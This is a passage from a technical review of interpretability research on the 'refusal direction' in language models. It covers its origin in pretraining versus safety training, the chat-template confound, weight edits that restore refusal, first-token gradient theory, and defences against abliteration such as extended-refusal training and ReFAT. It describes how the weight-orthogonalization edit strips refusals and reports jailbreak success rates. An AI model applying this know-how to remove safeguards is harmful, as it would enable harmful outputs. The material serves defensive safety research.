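Noise cannot explain the low similarity, because directions computed from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly (reliability was 0.99 in both models). But this agreement doesn't show that the base model's direction is the one that causes its refusals. With enough prompts, the base model in the example above would give (10, 2) every time, and its direction would still have a similarity of 0.2 with r.

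The paper also contrasts the refusal direction with a set of directions for moral content, which were almost fully formed by the end of pretraining, with a similarity of 0.999 to their final pretrained state. A fairer comparison is how far post-training moved the moral directions. Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, reduced their similarity to the base model's directions to 0.757, where it stayed. This is still far above the refusal direction's 0.155, but it shows that post-training can rotate a direction without building a new one.

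Training unrelated to safety can also rotate the refusal direction. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, fine-tuned three chat models on a mixture of reasoning problems and ordinary dialogue, and recomputed the direction as training went on. In all three models it drifted steadily away from its starting point, most sharply in the first of ten passes through the data. When they penalised changes in the activations' components along the original direction, the direction drifted less and the models kept more of their refusals. Some of the distance between the refusal directions of a base model and its chat version may therefore come from general post-training.

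*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) covers three base models trained with the same recipe, each post-trained four times with different random seeds. In five of the twelve resulting models, no candidate direction passed the usual selection tests. Four of those five came from the same base model, so every version of it failed. If the five failures were spread at random across the twelve models, some base model would fail in all four versions only about 3% of the time. The sample is small, and the tests measure whether a cleanly removable direction exists, not where it came from. Still, the pattern suggests that pretraining affects how separable refusal becomes, which would be surprising if safety training built the mechanism from nothing.

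The evidence suggests that the refusal direction comes partly from pretraining and partly from post-training, in proportions that vary by model. Pretraining seems to supply a signal that separates harmful from harmless requests, and in some models this signal already drives refusal. Post-training strengthens the signal's link to refusal and changes the direction, by a lot in OLMo 3 and apparently by less in the small Qwen model.

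### The chat-template confound

Subtracting a base model's activations from a chat model's usually mixes the effects of training and formatting. Chat models receive each request inside a chat template, a fixed arrangement of markers that shows where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, while base models usually receive the bare text.

Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, measured how much this matters in three model families. For each of 200 harmful prompts, Nakamura subtracted the base model's activation from the chat model's at the same layer, and made the differences the columns of a matrix. The study measured the matrix's effective rank, which is the number of directions needed to account for 95% of the sum of its squared entries. Nakamura then repeated the measurement with the same template for both models. A third version also subtracted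 the average shift on harmless prompts, to remove the effects of post-training that are common to all prompts.

The table gives the matrix's effective rank and the cosine similarity between its strongest direction and the chat model's difference in means. All figures are averages over layers, and the ranks are rounded.

| Model | Rank, different formats | Rank, same template | Similarity, different formats | Similarity, same template | Similarity, harmless shift also subtracted |
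|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46 | 12 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 34 | 17 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 34 | 16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

Formatting had inflated the rank by a factor of two to four. Matching the template corrected the rank but not the direction, because the largest part of the remaining shift was common to harmful and harmless prompts. Only the second subtraction recovered a direction close to the refusal direction.

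That recovery says less about origin than it may seem to. The average column of the third matrix is

(mean shift on harmful prompts) − (mean shift on harmless prompts) = d_chat − d_base

where each d is that model's own difference in means. Suppose d_chat is (0, 4). If the base model already had a shorter version of it, (0, 2), the result is (0, 2), which has a similarity of 1 with d_chat. If the base model had an unrelated difference of (1, 0), the result is (−1, 4), with a similarity of 0.97. An inherited direction and a new one both give high values, provided that post-training made the difference in means considerably longer.

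Using the same template does not make the two models fully comparable either. The base model has had little or no training on the template's markers, so its activations at those tokens may be unusual.

The confound barely weakens the evidence from Arditi and colleagues. They gave the chat models the opening part of the template and the base models no template, which should have made the two versions look less alike, but they still looked similar. Each model's harmful and harmless prompts also had the same format, so any constant effect of formatting cancels out when the two are compared. The confound is a more plausible explanation for the failed transfers. Du and colleagues gave the base versions of Gemma and Qwen turn markers like those of the chat models, but gave the base Llama only the labels "User" and "Assistant". This mismatch might have contributed to the poor transfer in Llama,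 but it cannot account for the poor transfer in Gemma.

Nakamura also tested which parts of the shift matter for refusal by projecting them out in the middle layers of the chat models. Removing the three strongest directions of the template-matched shift cut refusal from 99% to 0% in Gemma, from 96% to 54% in Qwen and from 97% to 80% in Llama. Removing three random directions hardly changed refusal. In Llama, removing the second-strongest direction alone had no effect, and bringing refusal down to 10% required removing 20 directions. A component's size is thus a poor guide to its effect on behaviour, and the same caution applies to the share of D along r. Nakamura measured only activations, so the low ranks do not show that D itself has low rank.

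### Writing refusal into the weights

If an edit can remove refusal, a similar edit might restore it. Chhabra and colleagues tried this on chat models that had lost some of their refusals when other developers fine-tuned them for medicine, law or finance. The simplest version of their edit is

W′ = W + α r rᵀW

where r is the refusal direction of the original chat model and α is a small positive number. Setting α to −1 gives weight orthogonalization, so the two edits differ only in the size and sign of one number. The formula multiplies what the matrix already writes along r by 1 + α. It cannot create a signal in a matrix that writes nothing there.

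Their full method applies the increase selectively. They find the directions that carry most of a matrix's output on harmful prompts, and let Π be the projection onto those directions. The edit becomes

W′ = W + α r rᵀΠW

For an output h = Wx, the new output is h + α(rᵀΠh) r. The edit still adds only a multiple of r, but the multiple depends on how much of the output lies along the directions typical of harmful prompts. The method for finding these directions comes from Wei and colleagues, who in 2024 looked for the ranks of a weight matrix that matter most for safety.

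The edit worked much better on Gemma 2 than on Llama-2. It cut the success rate of one automated attack from 36% to 0% on one fine-tuned Gemma model and from 66% to 1% on the other. On the three Llama-2 models, the rates fell from 31–66% to 6–47%. Harmful financial requests succeeded against the finance version of Gemma 71.8% of the time before the edit and 7.0% after it. The refusal rate for harmless requests changed by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points. Chhabra and colleagues tuned the edit's strength separately for each model, so a new model might need its own tuning to do as well.

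The edit restores refusal without undoing the change that weakened it. The earlier measurement showed that medical training had reduced the signal mainly by changing the inputs to the edited layer, and the edit compensates by amplifying that layer's output. Chhabra and colleagues describe it as restoring a signal that earlier layers no longer deliver, "rather than reverting a weight edit". Abliteration is the same kind of intervention, but it aims to remove refusal. It acts on the signal at a point the signal passes through, regardless of how training produced it.

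Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, added refusal to models' weights by training instead of by formula. For each chat model, they fine-tuned one copy to begin its answers to a category of harmful prompts with refusals and another to begin them with compliance. They then subtracted the second copy's weights from the first's, scaled the difference, and added it to the original model's weights.

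This difference isolates refusal better than D does. Both copies start from the same chat model and train on the same requests, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of what they both learn, just as a difference in means removes features common to harmful and harmless prompts. The share of this difference that lies along r would be easier to interpret than the share of D that does.

Kasliwal and colleagues allowed training to change only selected columns of the MLP output matrices. They chose the columns by estimating how much each contributes to refusal in the original model. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the columns that contribute least. The averages over their five categories of harmful request are:

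| Model | Version | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | unedited | 25.8% | 1.2% |
| | least relevant columns | 44.7% | 1.3% |
| | most relevant columns | 65.0% | 5.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | unedited | 22.6% | 0.4% |
| | least relevant columns | 65.4% | 8.2% |
| | most relevant columns | 69.0% | 5.6% |

The choice of columns made a large difference in Llama, which supports the estimates of relevance. It made very little difference in Gemma, where training the columns that had contributed least to refusal raised refusal almost as much as training the most relevant ones, but with more over-refusal. Each figure comes from a single training run, and Kasliwal and colleagues had chosen the strength of the edit for the most relevant columns, so training the least relevant ones might have worked better with its own setting.

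The Gemma result complements the argument about cutting paths. A model can learn to refuse through parts of the network that its existing refusals barely use, so writing a behaviour into some weights does not show that those weights produced it before. Neither kind of edit can therefore identify what the original safety training changed. Doing so requires the weights from before and after that training.

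## Why does safety training concentrate refusal in so few directions?

The most developed explanation is that the refusals in safety-training data mostly begin with the same few words. Each training step on such a refusal makes the same opening more likely, so it pushes the model's activations in the same direction whatever the request was about. Andrey Labunets's *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) derives this by following a single training step. Its tests on OLMo 2 1B, a small open model whose developers published its weights from each stage of training, support the explanation only in part.

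### The first few tokens

The explanation builds on *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave 330 harmful instructions to the chat version of Llama-2 7B, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they compared chat models with their base versions token by token along harmful answers, the predictions differed far more at the first few tokens than at later ones.

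Base models can already finish a refusal once it has been started. The base Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but when its answer had to begin with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect by teaching the model to start a refusal.

A model predicts the first token of its answer from the activation at the end of the chat template. Researchers usually estimate the refusal direction at the same position, using a difference in means, so training on the first token acts directly on the activations they later measure. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the signal of harmfulness is much clearer at these template tokens than at the answer tokens.

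### The gradient of the first token

To predict a token, the model turns the last layer's activation h into a score for every token in its vocabulary. In this section, W is the output matrix that does this, not a writing matrix, and r is the first token of a training refusal, not the refusal direction. The score of token k is

oₖ = wₖᵀh + bₖ

where the output vector wₖ is the column of W for that token and bₖ is a constant. The model's probability for token k is pₖ = exp(oₖ) / Σⱼ exp(oⱼ), and the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of r:

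loss = −log p_r = −o_r + log Σⱼ exp(oⱼ)

Differentiating the first term with respect to h gives −w_r. Differentiating the second gives Σⱼ pⱼwⱼ, which is Wp, the average of all the output vectors weighted by their probabilities. The gradient is therefore

g = −w_r + Wp

Training moves against the gradient, so it moves h towards the output vector of the refusal's first token and away from those of the tokens the model currently expects.

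Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, "I", "Sure" and "Here", with output vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2). On one harmful prompt the model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The probability-weighted average of the output vectors, Wp, is then (0.2, 1.4), and training towards "I" pushes h along (1.8, −1.4). On another harmful prompt the probabilities are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and the push is along (1.8, 1.4). The average push is (1.8, 0), which points along the output vector for "I", because the model favours a different token on each prompt and the pushes away from those tokens cancel.

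The gradient shrinks close to zero as training succeeds, because Wp almost equals w_r once the model nearly always opens with "I". Even with varied openings, the gradients are not completely independent if the model expects much the same tokens on every prompt, because Wp is then nearly the same vector each time.

### Why later tokens contribute less

The same formula helps explain why training changes later tokens so little. After "I cannot", a base model already assigns high probability to the rest of a refusal, so Wp is close to the next token's output vector, leaving little to learn. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that if the model gives every later token a probability above 1 − ε, those tokens' contributions to the gradient shrink towards zero as ε does.

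Real refusals are less predictable than the theorem assumes. Lyu and colleagues treat probabilities of around 0.5 as high for ordinary text. If a refusal's first token has a probability of 0.05 and a later one has 0.5, the gap that training has to close is 0.95 for the first token and still 0.5 for the later one. A refusal can have hundreds of later tokens, so their combined effect may be considerable, though they vary more between refusals than the first token does.

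Robin Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, concludes more strongly that standard training objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however well they are optimised. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, also attribute shallow alignment to a training signal that weakens along the answer. Other training methods can affect later parts of the answer. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages raised the average suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 to 9.0, from 3.3 with standard preference training.

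However, safety training that affects later tokens does not necessarily involve more directions. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the request before it commits to a decision. This spreads the effect of training over the whole assessment, but overwriting the decision still made replies safer or less safe. Such a model could still represent its decision along a single direction.

### From a weight update to an activation change

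Training changes the weights, and activations change only as a result. Let J be the Jacobian of h, a matrix that records how much each coordinate of h changes per unit change in each weight. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is Jᵀg. A training step of size η changes the weights by −ηJᵀg, and multiplying by J converts this into a change in the activation:

Δh ≈ −η J Jᵀg

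The matrix JJᵀ amplifies some directions more than others. For example, if it multiplies the first coordinate by 4 and leaves the second unchanged, a desired activation change along (1, 1) becomes one along (4, 1). The actual change can never point against the desired one, but the angle between them can be large. Gradients that share a direction therefore produce activation changes that share a direction only if JJᵀ is similar across prompts.

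A training step on prompt a also changes the activation on prompt b, by approximately −η J_b J_aᵀg_a, which can be large when the two prompts' Jacobians are similar. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, measured the corresponding quantity for token scores while teaching base models to refuse. It was high between harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful, and stayed high throughout training, while refusals of both kinds of prompt rose together. This could explain how refusal spreads to topics missing from the training data, and why over-refusal spreads with it. Labunets leaves this effect out, computing each update from one prompt and measuring it on the same prompt.

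### Stable rank

To test whether many updates share a direction, one can stack them as the rows of a matrix M and compute its stable rank. If the singular values of M are σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, then

sr(M) = ‖M‖_F² / ‖M‖₂² = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

A matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 1 has rank 3 but stable rank 11/9, or about 1.22, because most of its content lies along one direction.

Labunets proves a lemma about the stable rank of the training targets. Let E be a matrix with one row per refusal and one column per token in the vocabulary, where a 1 marks the refusal's first token and every other entry is 0. Each row has only one 1, so the columns are perpendicular to one another. The squared length of a column is the number of refusals that begin with its token, and these counts are the squared singular values of E. They add up to the number of refusals N, so

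sr(E) = N / (count of the commonest first token) = 1 / (its frequency)

If 100 refusals all begin with the same token, the stable rank is 100/100 = 1. If four openings are equally common, it is 100/25 = 4. If the four openings occur 70, 10, 10 and 10 times, it is 100/70, or about 1.43. It would still be about 1.43 if the other 30 refusals each began with a different token, because only the frequency of the most common opening matters. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2025) proved the same relation for ordinary text in *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* In their example, the stable rank was about 26, which means that the most common token made up about 4% of the text.

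Safety data is much more repetitive than that. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analysed three collections of about 100,000 safety answers each. Distinct word pairs made up 4.8% of all word pairs in WildJailbreak, 10.3% in the safety part of Tülu 3 and 15.2% in WildGuardMix, compared with 20.5% in general answers. These figures cover whole answers, so they do not give the frequency of the most common opening, which the lemma requires.

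The lemma describes only the targets. The gradients at the last layer, stacked into a matrix, are (P − E)Wᵀ, where each row of P holds the model's probabilities for one prompt. P and W can each raise or lower the stable rank, so only measurement can show whether varied openings lead to varied gradients.

### Do the updates match the refusal direction?

Labunets took 60 prompts from each of seven sets, made one very small training step on the first token of an answer to each prompt, recorded how the activation changed, and restored the weights. The answers were either the model's own refusals, its answers after ablation, or random English words. If refusal training creates the refusal direction, the average change from training on refusals should point along it.

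Training on refusals moved the activations along the refusal direction, and training on the other two kinds of answer moved them the opposite way. The effect was clearest at layer 7, one of the layers where the direction is most effective, and weaker at the last layer. The formula predicts the reversal for random words. Before training, the model already assigns high probability to its usual refusal opening, so Wp is close to that opening's output vector, and training on any other word pushes the activations away from it.

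At layer 7, the main axis of the changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction, ignoring sign. Unrelated directions in a stream of 2,048 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. But 0.56² is 0.31, so 69% of the axis's squared length lies outside the refusal direction.

The changes matched the wider refusal subspace less consistently. This subspace consists of the directions in which activations on individual harmful prompts vary around their average. At the last layer, changes from training on refusals overlapped with it more than changes from training on the other answers did, on all seven sets of prompts. At layer 7, the overlap was lower and depended more on the set of prompts than on the kind of answer, so the refusal-specific match at that layer is mostly between averages.

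Labunets also compared the stable rank of the changes with that of the refusal residuals (the activations on harmful prompts minus the average activation on harmless ones). Both were about 1 to 3. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any group of activations whose average is far from the harmless average gives residuals with a low stable rank, whatever caused the separation.

All these updates start from the finished chat model, whose Jacobians safety training has already shaped. They show that further refusal training would push along the existing direction, which could be true even if something other than refusal training had created that direction. Repeating the test from the base model would address this limitation. The experiments on base models suggest that pretraining supplies part of the direction, and the first-token account does not explain that part.

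### How stable rank carries across layers

The refusal direction works best in the middle layers, so the effect of varied openings on the gradients has to travel back to them from the last layer. If every prompt had the same Jacobian between two neighbouring layers, the stable rank of the gradients could change by at most a factor of κ² from one layer to the next, where κ is the Jacobian's largest singular value divided by its smallest. Over several layers, this bound becomes too loose to be useful. With κ = 2, it would allow a change by a factor of 4⁸, or 65,536, over the eight steps from layer 15 to layer 7. The bound's assumption also fails, because attention makes the Jacobian differ from prompt to prompt.

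Labunets therefore measured the change directly by pairing the same 80 harmful prompts with refusals drawn from a pool of between 1 and 16 openings, without retraining the model. More openings generally raised the stable rank of the gradients, though at the last layer the increase soon levelled off because P stayed the same. From layer 15 to layer 7, the stable rank grew by a factor of 1.9 to 2.5 in all nine settings. These figures imply a stable rank of about 1.9 at layer 7 even with a single opening, so identical openings do not confine the gradients to one line.

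In a related experiment, Labunets varied the prompts instead and measured activation changes as well as gradients. The stable rank of the gradients again about doubled on the way back to layer 7, but the stable rank of the activation changes, which are closer to what ablation acts on, fell by 17% on average.

Labunets also fitted one linear map from the layer-15 gradients to the layer-7 gradients, to replace the worst-case bound with a tighter one. For 16 openings, a map using 20 directions left about 35% of the squared size of the layer-7 gradients unexplained. Its estimate of the change in stable rank was off by 34%, which gives a range whose top is twice its bottom. Labunets fitted the map to the same 80 prompts used to measure the error and describes the result as a check of fit, not an independent prediction.

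### Uniform and varied openings

If the explanation is right, ablation should remove less refusal when the training refusals begin in more varied ways. Labunets first looked for this in the unmodified model by comparing groups of prompts whose refusals in WildJailbreak differed in how varied their openings were. In groups with more varied openings, the refusal residuals had higher stable rank, and ablation changed the harmfulness of the answers less. But the model was the same throughout, and OLMo's own refusals were much less varied than the dataset's. The groups with more varied refusals may simply have had more varied prompts.

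The fine-tuning experiment controls for this. Labunets trained copies of OLMo to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 equally common refusal openings. Labunets compared the copies at the earliest point where each refused at least 60% of the questions. Copies trained with more openings had refusal residuals with a higher stable rank, especially in the middle and late layers, and more of their refusals survived ablation.

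Labunets followed two of the copies through training. Ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16, which is 22 and 15 fewer refusals on 40 questions. Each figure is the largest value from a single training run, so the gap between them could partly be chance.

In both runs, ablation worked best soon after the model learned to refuse, and it became less effective with further training even though the openings did not change. OLMo's published checkpoints show a similar discrepancy. The refusal directions after supervised fine-tuning and after later training were closely aligned, and the residuals had similar stable ranks, yet ablation removed much less refusal from the supervised fine-tuning checkpoint. Stable rank is therefore not the only thing that determines how well ablation works.

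Another possible explanation is that the copies started from a model that already refused harmful requests. Training on refusals with a familiar opening could connect chemistry questions to the existing refusal mechanism, which ablation removes easily, while unfamiliar openings might lead the model to learn other ways to refuse. Varied openings would then protect refusals added later but might do little for a model that learned to refuse with them from the start. Labunets also tested only removing a single direction, and considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete defence.

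### Evidence from over-refusal

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained base models on real harmful requests. Using base models avoids the problem of an existing refusal mechanism. They mixed 256 refusals with 1,024 ordinary examples and varied only the refusals' wording. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B then answered two test sets of harmless prompts that sound harmful, and how often it answered harmful prompts.

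| Refusals in training | Harmless, XSTest | Harmless, OKTest | Harmful, AdvBench | Harmful, MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard refusal phrase, then explanation | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| One of 15 varied phrases, then explanation | 55% | 55% | 2% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then explanation | 44% | 46% | 2% | 4% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |

Varying the phrase reduced over-refusal without making the model answer more harmful requests. The polite opening was nearly as damaging as the standard refusal, despite containing no refusal. This fits the gradient formula, in which a repeated first token produces a shared pull regardless of its meaning. Moving the refusal phrase from the beginning of the answer to the end also reduced over-refusal, raising the share of harmless prompts answered from 39% to 60% on XSTest and from 41% to 54% on OKTest.

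Kim and Kim showed that repeated openings affect behaviour, but they did not estimate or ablate refusal directions, so their results do not show that repeated openings concentrate refusal in one direction. Ablating the refusal directions of the models they trained would test this directly. If the first-token account is right, ablation should work best on the models trained with a single repeated opening and worst on those trained with explanations only.

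Refusal might stay concentrated even if refusals did not share a common opening. Whether to refuse is a yes-or-no decision, which a model can represent along one direction in its middle layers, leaving later layers to choose the words. The usual selection method also favours directions that control the opening, because it scores candidates by the answer's first token. Either a common opening or a common decision could explain the features shared by the eleven kinds of refusal in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. Separating the two explanations would require training that varies more than the first word, such as training on long refusals that discuss the request before declining it.

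## Why do defences that spread refusal across directions resist the edit?

The edit removes everything a model writes along one direction, so refusal survives if it can reach the output through other directions. Researchers have produced models that resist the edit either by training them on long, varied refusals or by removing the refusal direction while the model learns to refuse. Both methods leave far more refusal in place after the edit. The usual explanation is that refusal has spread over many directions, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the defences work.

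### Training on long refusals

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that the edit works because ordinary refusals are short and formulaic. They collected 4,289 harmful prompts from four public datasets and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a longer reply to each, with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a short ethical reason. To keep the models useful, they added 5,711 harmless instructions with normal answers. They then fine-tuned the models on these 10,000 examples, a method they call extended-refusal training.

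They then edited the original and retrained versions of three chat models and asked each version 550 harmful questions. Another language model judged the answers. In the table, perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens.

| Model | Refusal before edit | Refusal after edit | Coherent answers after edit | MMLU, before and after | Perplexity, before and after |
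|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, original | 100.0% | 20.7% | 100.0% | 47.5, 46.8 | 14.1, 18.5 |
| Llama-2 7B, retrained | 100.0% | 92.7% | 89.1% | 46.4, 41.8 | 16.7, 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, original | 93.1% | 15.1% | 100.0% | 65.6, 64.0 | 21.6, 22.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, retrained | 100.0% | 90.9% | 98.7% | 65.0, 64.5 | 23.7, 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, original | 93.8% | 13.6% | 100.0% | 60.9, 59.6 | 24.1, 24.7 |
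| Qwen2.5 1.5B, retrained | 100.0% | 96.7% | 96.2% | 59.6, 54.4 | 26.7, 49.5 |

A separate safety classifier gave similar refusal rates for the retrained models after the edit, between 89.3% and 94.6%. Incoherent answers cannot explain the result either, because the retrained Llama-2 still coherently refused about 82% of the questions even if the judge counted every incoherent answer as a refusal. This assumes that both scores cover the same answers.

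The experiment did not control for the amount of refusal training, so some of the retrained models' resistance might come from seeing thousands of extra refusals, whatever their form. *Beyond Surface Alignment* measured the effect of extra training on ordinary refusals. After this training, removing the refusal direction produced harmful answers to 73.3% of prompts in Llama-2 7B, compared with 90.4% without the extra training. In Llama-3 8B, the figures were 83.5% and 92.5%. Extra training on ordinary refusals helps a little, so the form of the refusals probably accounts for most of the resistance that Abu Shairah and colleagues found. They did not measure over-refusal, so it is unclear whether the retrained models also refuse more harmless requests.

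### Why the edit does more damage

The edit lowered the original Llama-2's MMLU score by 0.7 points and the retrained version's by 4.6 points. It raised the perplexity of the original Qwen2.5 1.5B by 0.6 and that of the retrained version by 22.8. Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest that refusal has become more entangled with the retrained models' general abilities.

Entanglement would produce this pattern if the estimated direction mixed refusal with something else. Suppose refusal depends on the direction (1, 0) and some ability needed for ordinary text depends on (0, 1). If harmful and harmless prompts differ along both, the difference in means might give r = (0.6, 0.8). Removing r leaves 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the refusal signal but only 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the signal for the other ability. The edited model would still refuse often and write worse. Such mixing is plausible after extended-refusal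 training, because describing a topic and giving reasons uses more of a model's abilities than repeating a stock phrase.

However, the way the researchers chose the direction could produce the same pattern without any entanglement. For each model, they chose the direction whose removal lowered refusal the most, among those that left at least 70% of answers coherent. In the original models, removing one of the candidate directions eliminated most of the refusal with almost no damage. If no candidate works that well in a retrained model, the chosen direction may be one whose removal lowers refusal slightly by damaging the model. Across candidates, lower refusal tended to go with lower MMLU scores and higher perplexity, but this is consistent with both explanations.

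Qwen2.5 3B fits the entanglement account poorly. The edit lowered the retrained version's MMLU score by only half a point, less than it lowered the original's, and the retrained version still refused 90.9% of the questions. The edit seems to have missed most of what produces refusal in this model.

### What the distance between prompts shows

To explain the resistance, Abu Shairah and colleagues measured the distance between the models' average final activations on harmful and harmless prompts, before and after the edit. The edit reduced this distance by 26% to 38% in the original models and by 10% to 18% in the retrained ones. The researchers concluded that the retrained models can still separate harmful requests from harmless ones because refusal is distributed more widely.

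The paper's own figures show that distance between the averages does not produce refusal by itself. The edit reduced that distance from 112.0 to 83.3 in the original Llama-2, and from 74.6 to 61.0 in the retrained one. The original model's averages were therefore further apart after the edit than the retrained model's were before it, yet the edited original refused only 20.7% of the questions. The two models may scale their activations differently, so the percentage falls are a fairer comparison.

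But the percentages also don't measure how many directions carry refusal. Suppose that in one model the averages differ by 3 along a single refusal direction and by 4 along a direction for subject matter. Removing the refusal direction reduces the distance between them from 5 to 4, or by 20%. If the differences in another model are 5 and 12, the distance falls from 13 to 12, or by 8%. In both models a single direction carries refusal and the edit removes all of it, but the fall is smaller in the second because subject matter makes up more of the distance.

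Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, tested whether a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts must also carry refusal. In Llama-3.2-1B, they compared the difference in means with a second direction that also accounts for the activations' spread. The second direction separated the prompts perfectly, and the difference in means did so almost perfectly. A classifier scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. Removing the second direction raised the score from 0.08 to 0.40, whereas removing the difference in means raised it to 0.54. The second direction already separated the prompts at the model's first layer, before any processing that could amount to a decision to refuse, so it probably tracks the content of the prompt.

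In copies of the model trained to resist the edit, a direction found in the same way still separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, but removing it left the score at 0.04. The two kinds of prompt can therefore stay far apart for reasons that have little to do with refusal.

### Refusal that comes later

A model trained on extended refusals might resist the edit even if its refusal still depends on a single direction. The training teaches the model to begin with an overview, so the refusal comes a paragraph into the answer. Researchers estimate the refusal direction from activations before the answer begins, when the model is about to write a neutral sentence about the topic. The model may compute the refusal only later, after processing its own overview. In that case, the estimated direction could miss the one that causes refusal, and the edit would remove the wrong direction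 at every token.

Some evidence suggests that position matters this much. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that in reasoning models, the end of the prompt and the chain of thought give quite different directions. Brugere and colleagues found that the choice of token matters even among the last five tokens of the prompt, with the harm score of the edited Llama-3.2-1B ranging from 0.29 to 0.76 depending on which token they used to estimate the direction.

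An experiment in *Beyond Surface Alignment* counts against the rival explanation, because late refusals there depended on the usual direction. The experiment used a method from Qi and colleagues to train models to refuse even after the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer. Llama-3 8B learned to do this, and forcing it to begin with a harmful opening then succeeded only 3.0% of the time, compared with 82.7% after ordinary refusal training. But removing the refusal direction still produced harmful answers to 77.7% of prompts. If the late refusals had used a different direction, they should have stopped many of these answers.

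This does not rule out the explanation. That Llama-3 model still refuses an ordinary harmful prompt at once, so its decision is present before the answer begins, and the usual estimate can find it. A model that always writes an overview first may have no decision to find by then.

The overviews may also help the model resist the edit because they begin with different words for different topics. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* found that varied openings by themselves seem to make refusal less concentrated. Another possible explanation, which Young raises, is self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a part of the model that researchers have removed. After a complete weight edit, the later layers could do this only along other directions.

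Rearranging the replies would distinguish between most of these explanations. One could train three copies of a model on the same prompts and sentences. The first copy would learn the replies in their original order. The second would learn to begin every answer, whether the prompt was harmful or harmless, with the same neutral sentence, so the refusal would still come late but the openings would not vary. The third would learn to begin with the refusal. The table shows which copies should resist the edit under each explanation.

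| Order of the reply | Refusal comes late | Openings vary | Long, reasoned content spreads refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overview, refusal, reason | resists | resists | resists |
| Fixed sentence, overview, refusal, reason | resists | does not resist | resists |
| Refusal, reason, overview | does not resist | does not resist | resists |

The copies should refuse equally often before the edit. Otherwise, a difference afterwards might only reflect how thoroughly each copy had learned to refuse. If the third copy resisted the edit as well as the first, spreading would be the best of the three explanations.

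### Training without the direction

A defence can also change the conditions under which the model learns to refuse, rather than the refusals themselves. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) introduced ReFAT, an early method of this kind designed mainly to defend against jailbreak prompts. They found that successful jailbreaks shift a model's activations in roughly the opposite direction to r. When they restored the component along r to its usual level for harmful prompts, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working. Removing the direction during training could therefore stand in for a wide range of attacks, without a computationally intensive search for jailbreak prompts.

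ReFAT fine-tunes the model to minimise

loss = −E_harmful[p log P(y | x, r removed) + (1 − p) log P(y | x)] − E_harmless[log P(y | x)]

where E is an average over training examples, x is a prompt, y is the desired answer and p is the probability of removing the direction. For harmful prompts y is a refusal, and for harmless ones it is a helpful answer. Yu and colleagues set p to 0.5, so the model has to refuse without the direction about half the time.

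When the direction is missing, the model at first tends to comply, and the loss is high. Harmful prompts still differ from harmless ones along other directions, so training strengthens connections that lead from those differences to refusal. Yu and colleagues also recomputed the direction every four training steps, so if refusal moved to a new direction that the difference in means could find, that direction would soon be removed too. Training therefore favours a refusal that does not depend on any direction this estimate can find.

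The table shows attack success rates, averaged over three automated judges. All but the last column are for models with the refusal direction removed.

| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT | ReFAT, nothing removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% | 7.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% | 5.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% | 5.2% |

In Llama-3, removing the direction after ReFAT added less than three percentage points to the rate of harmful answers. In the other two models it added about 14 or 15 points, so some of their refusal still depended on a direction that the estimation method could find. ReFAT lowered Llama-3's MMLU score by only 0.7 points, and the model answered slightly more of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. However, in a 2026 benchmark by Brugere and colleagues, ReFAT scored below the undefended models on average.

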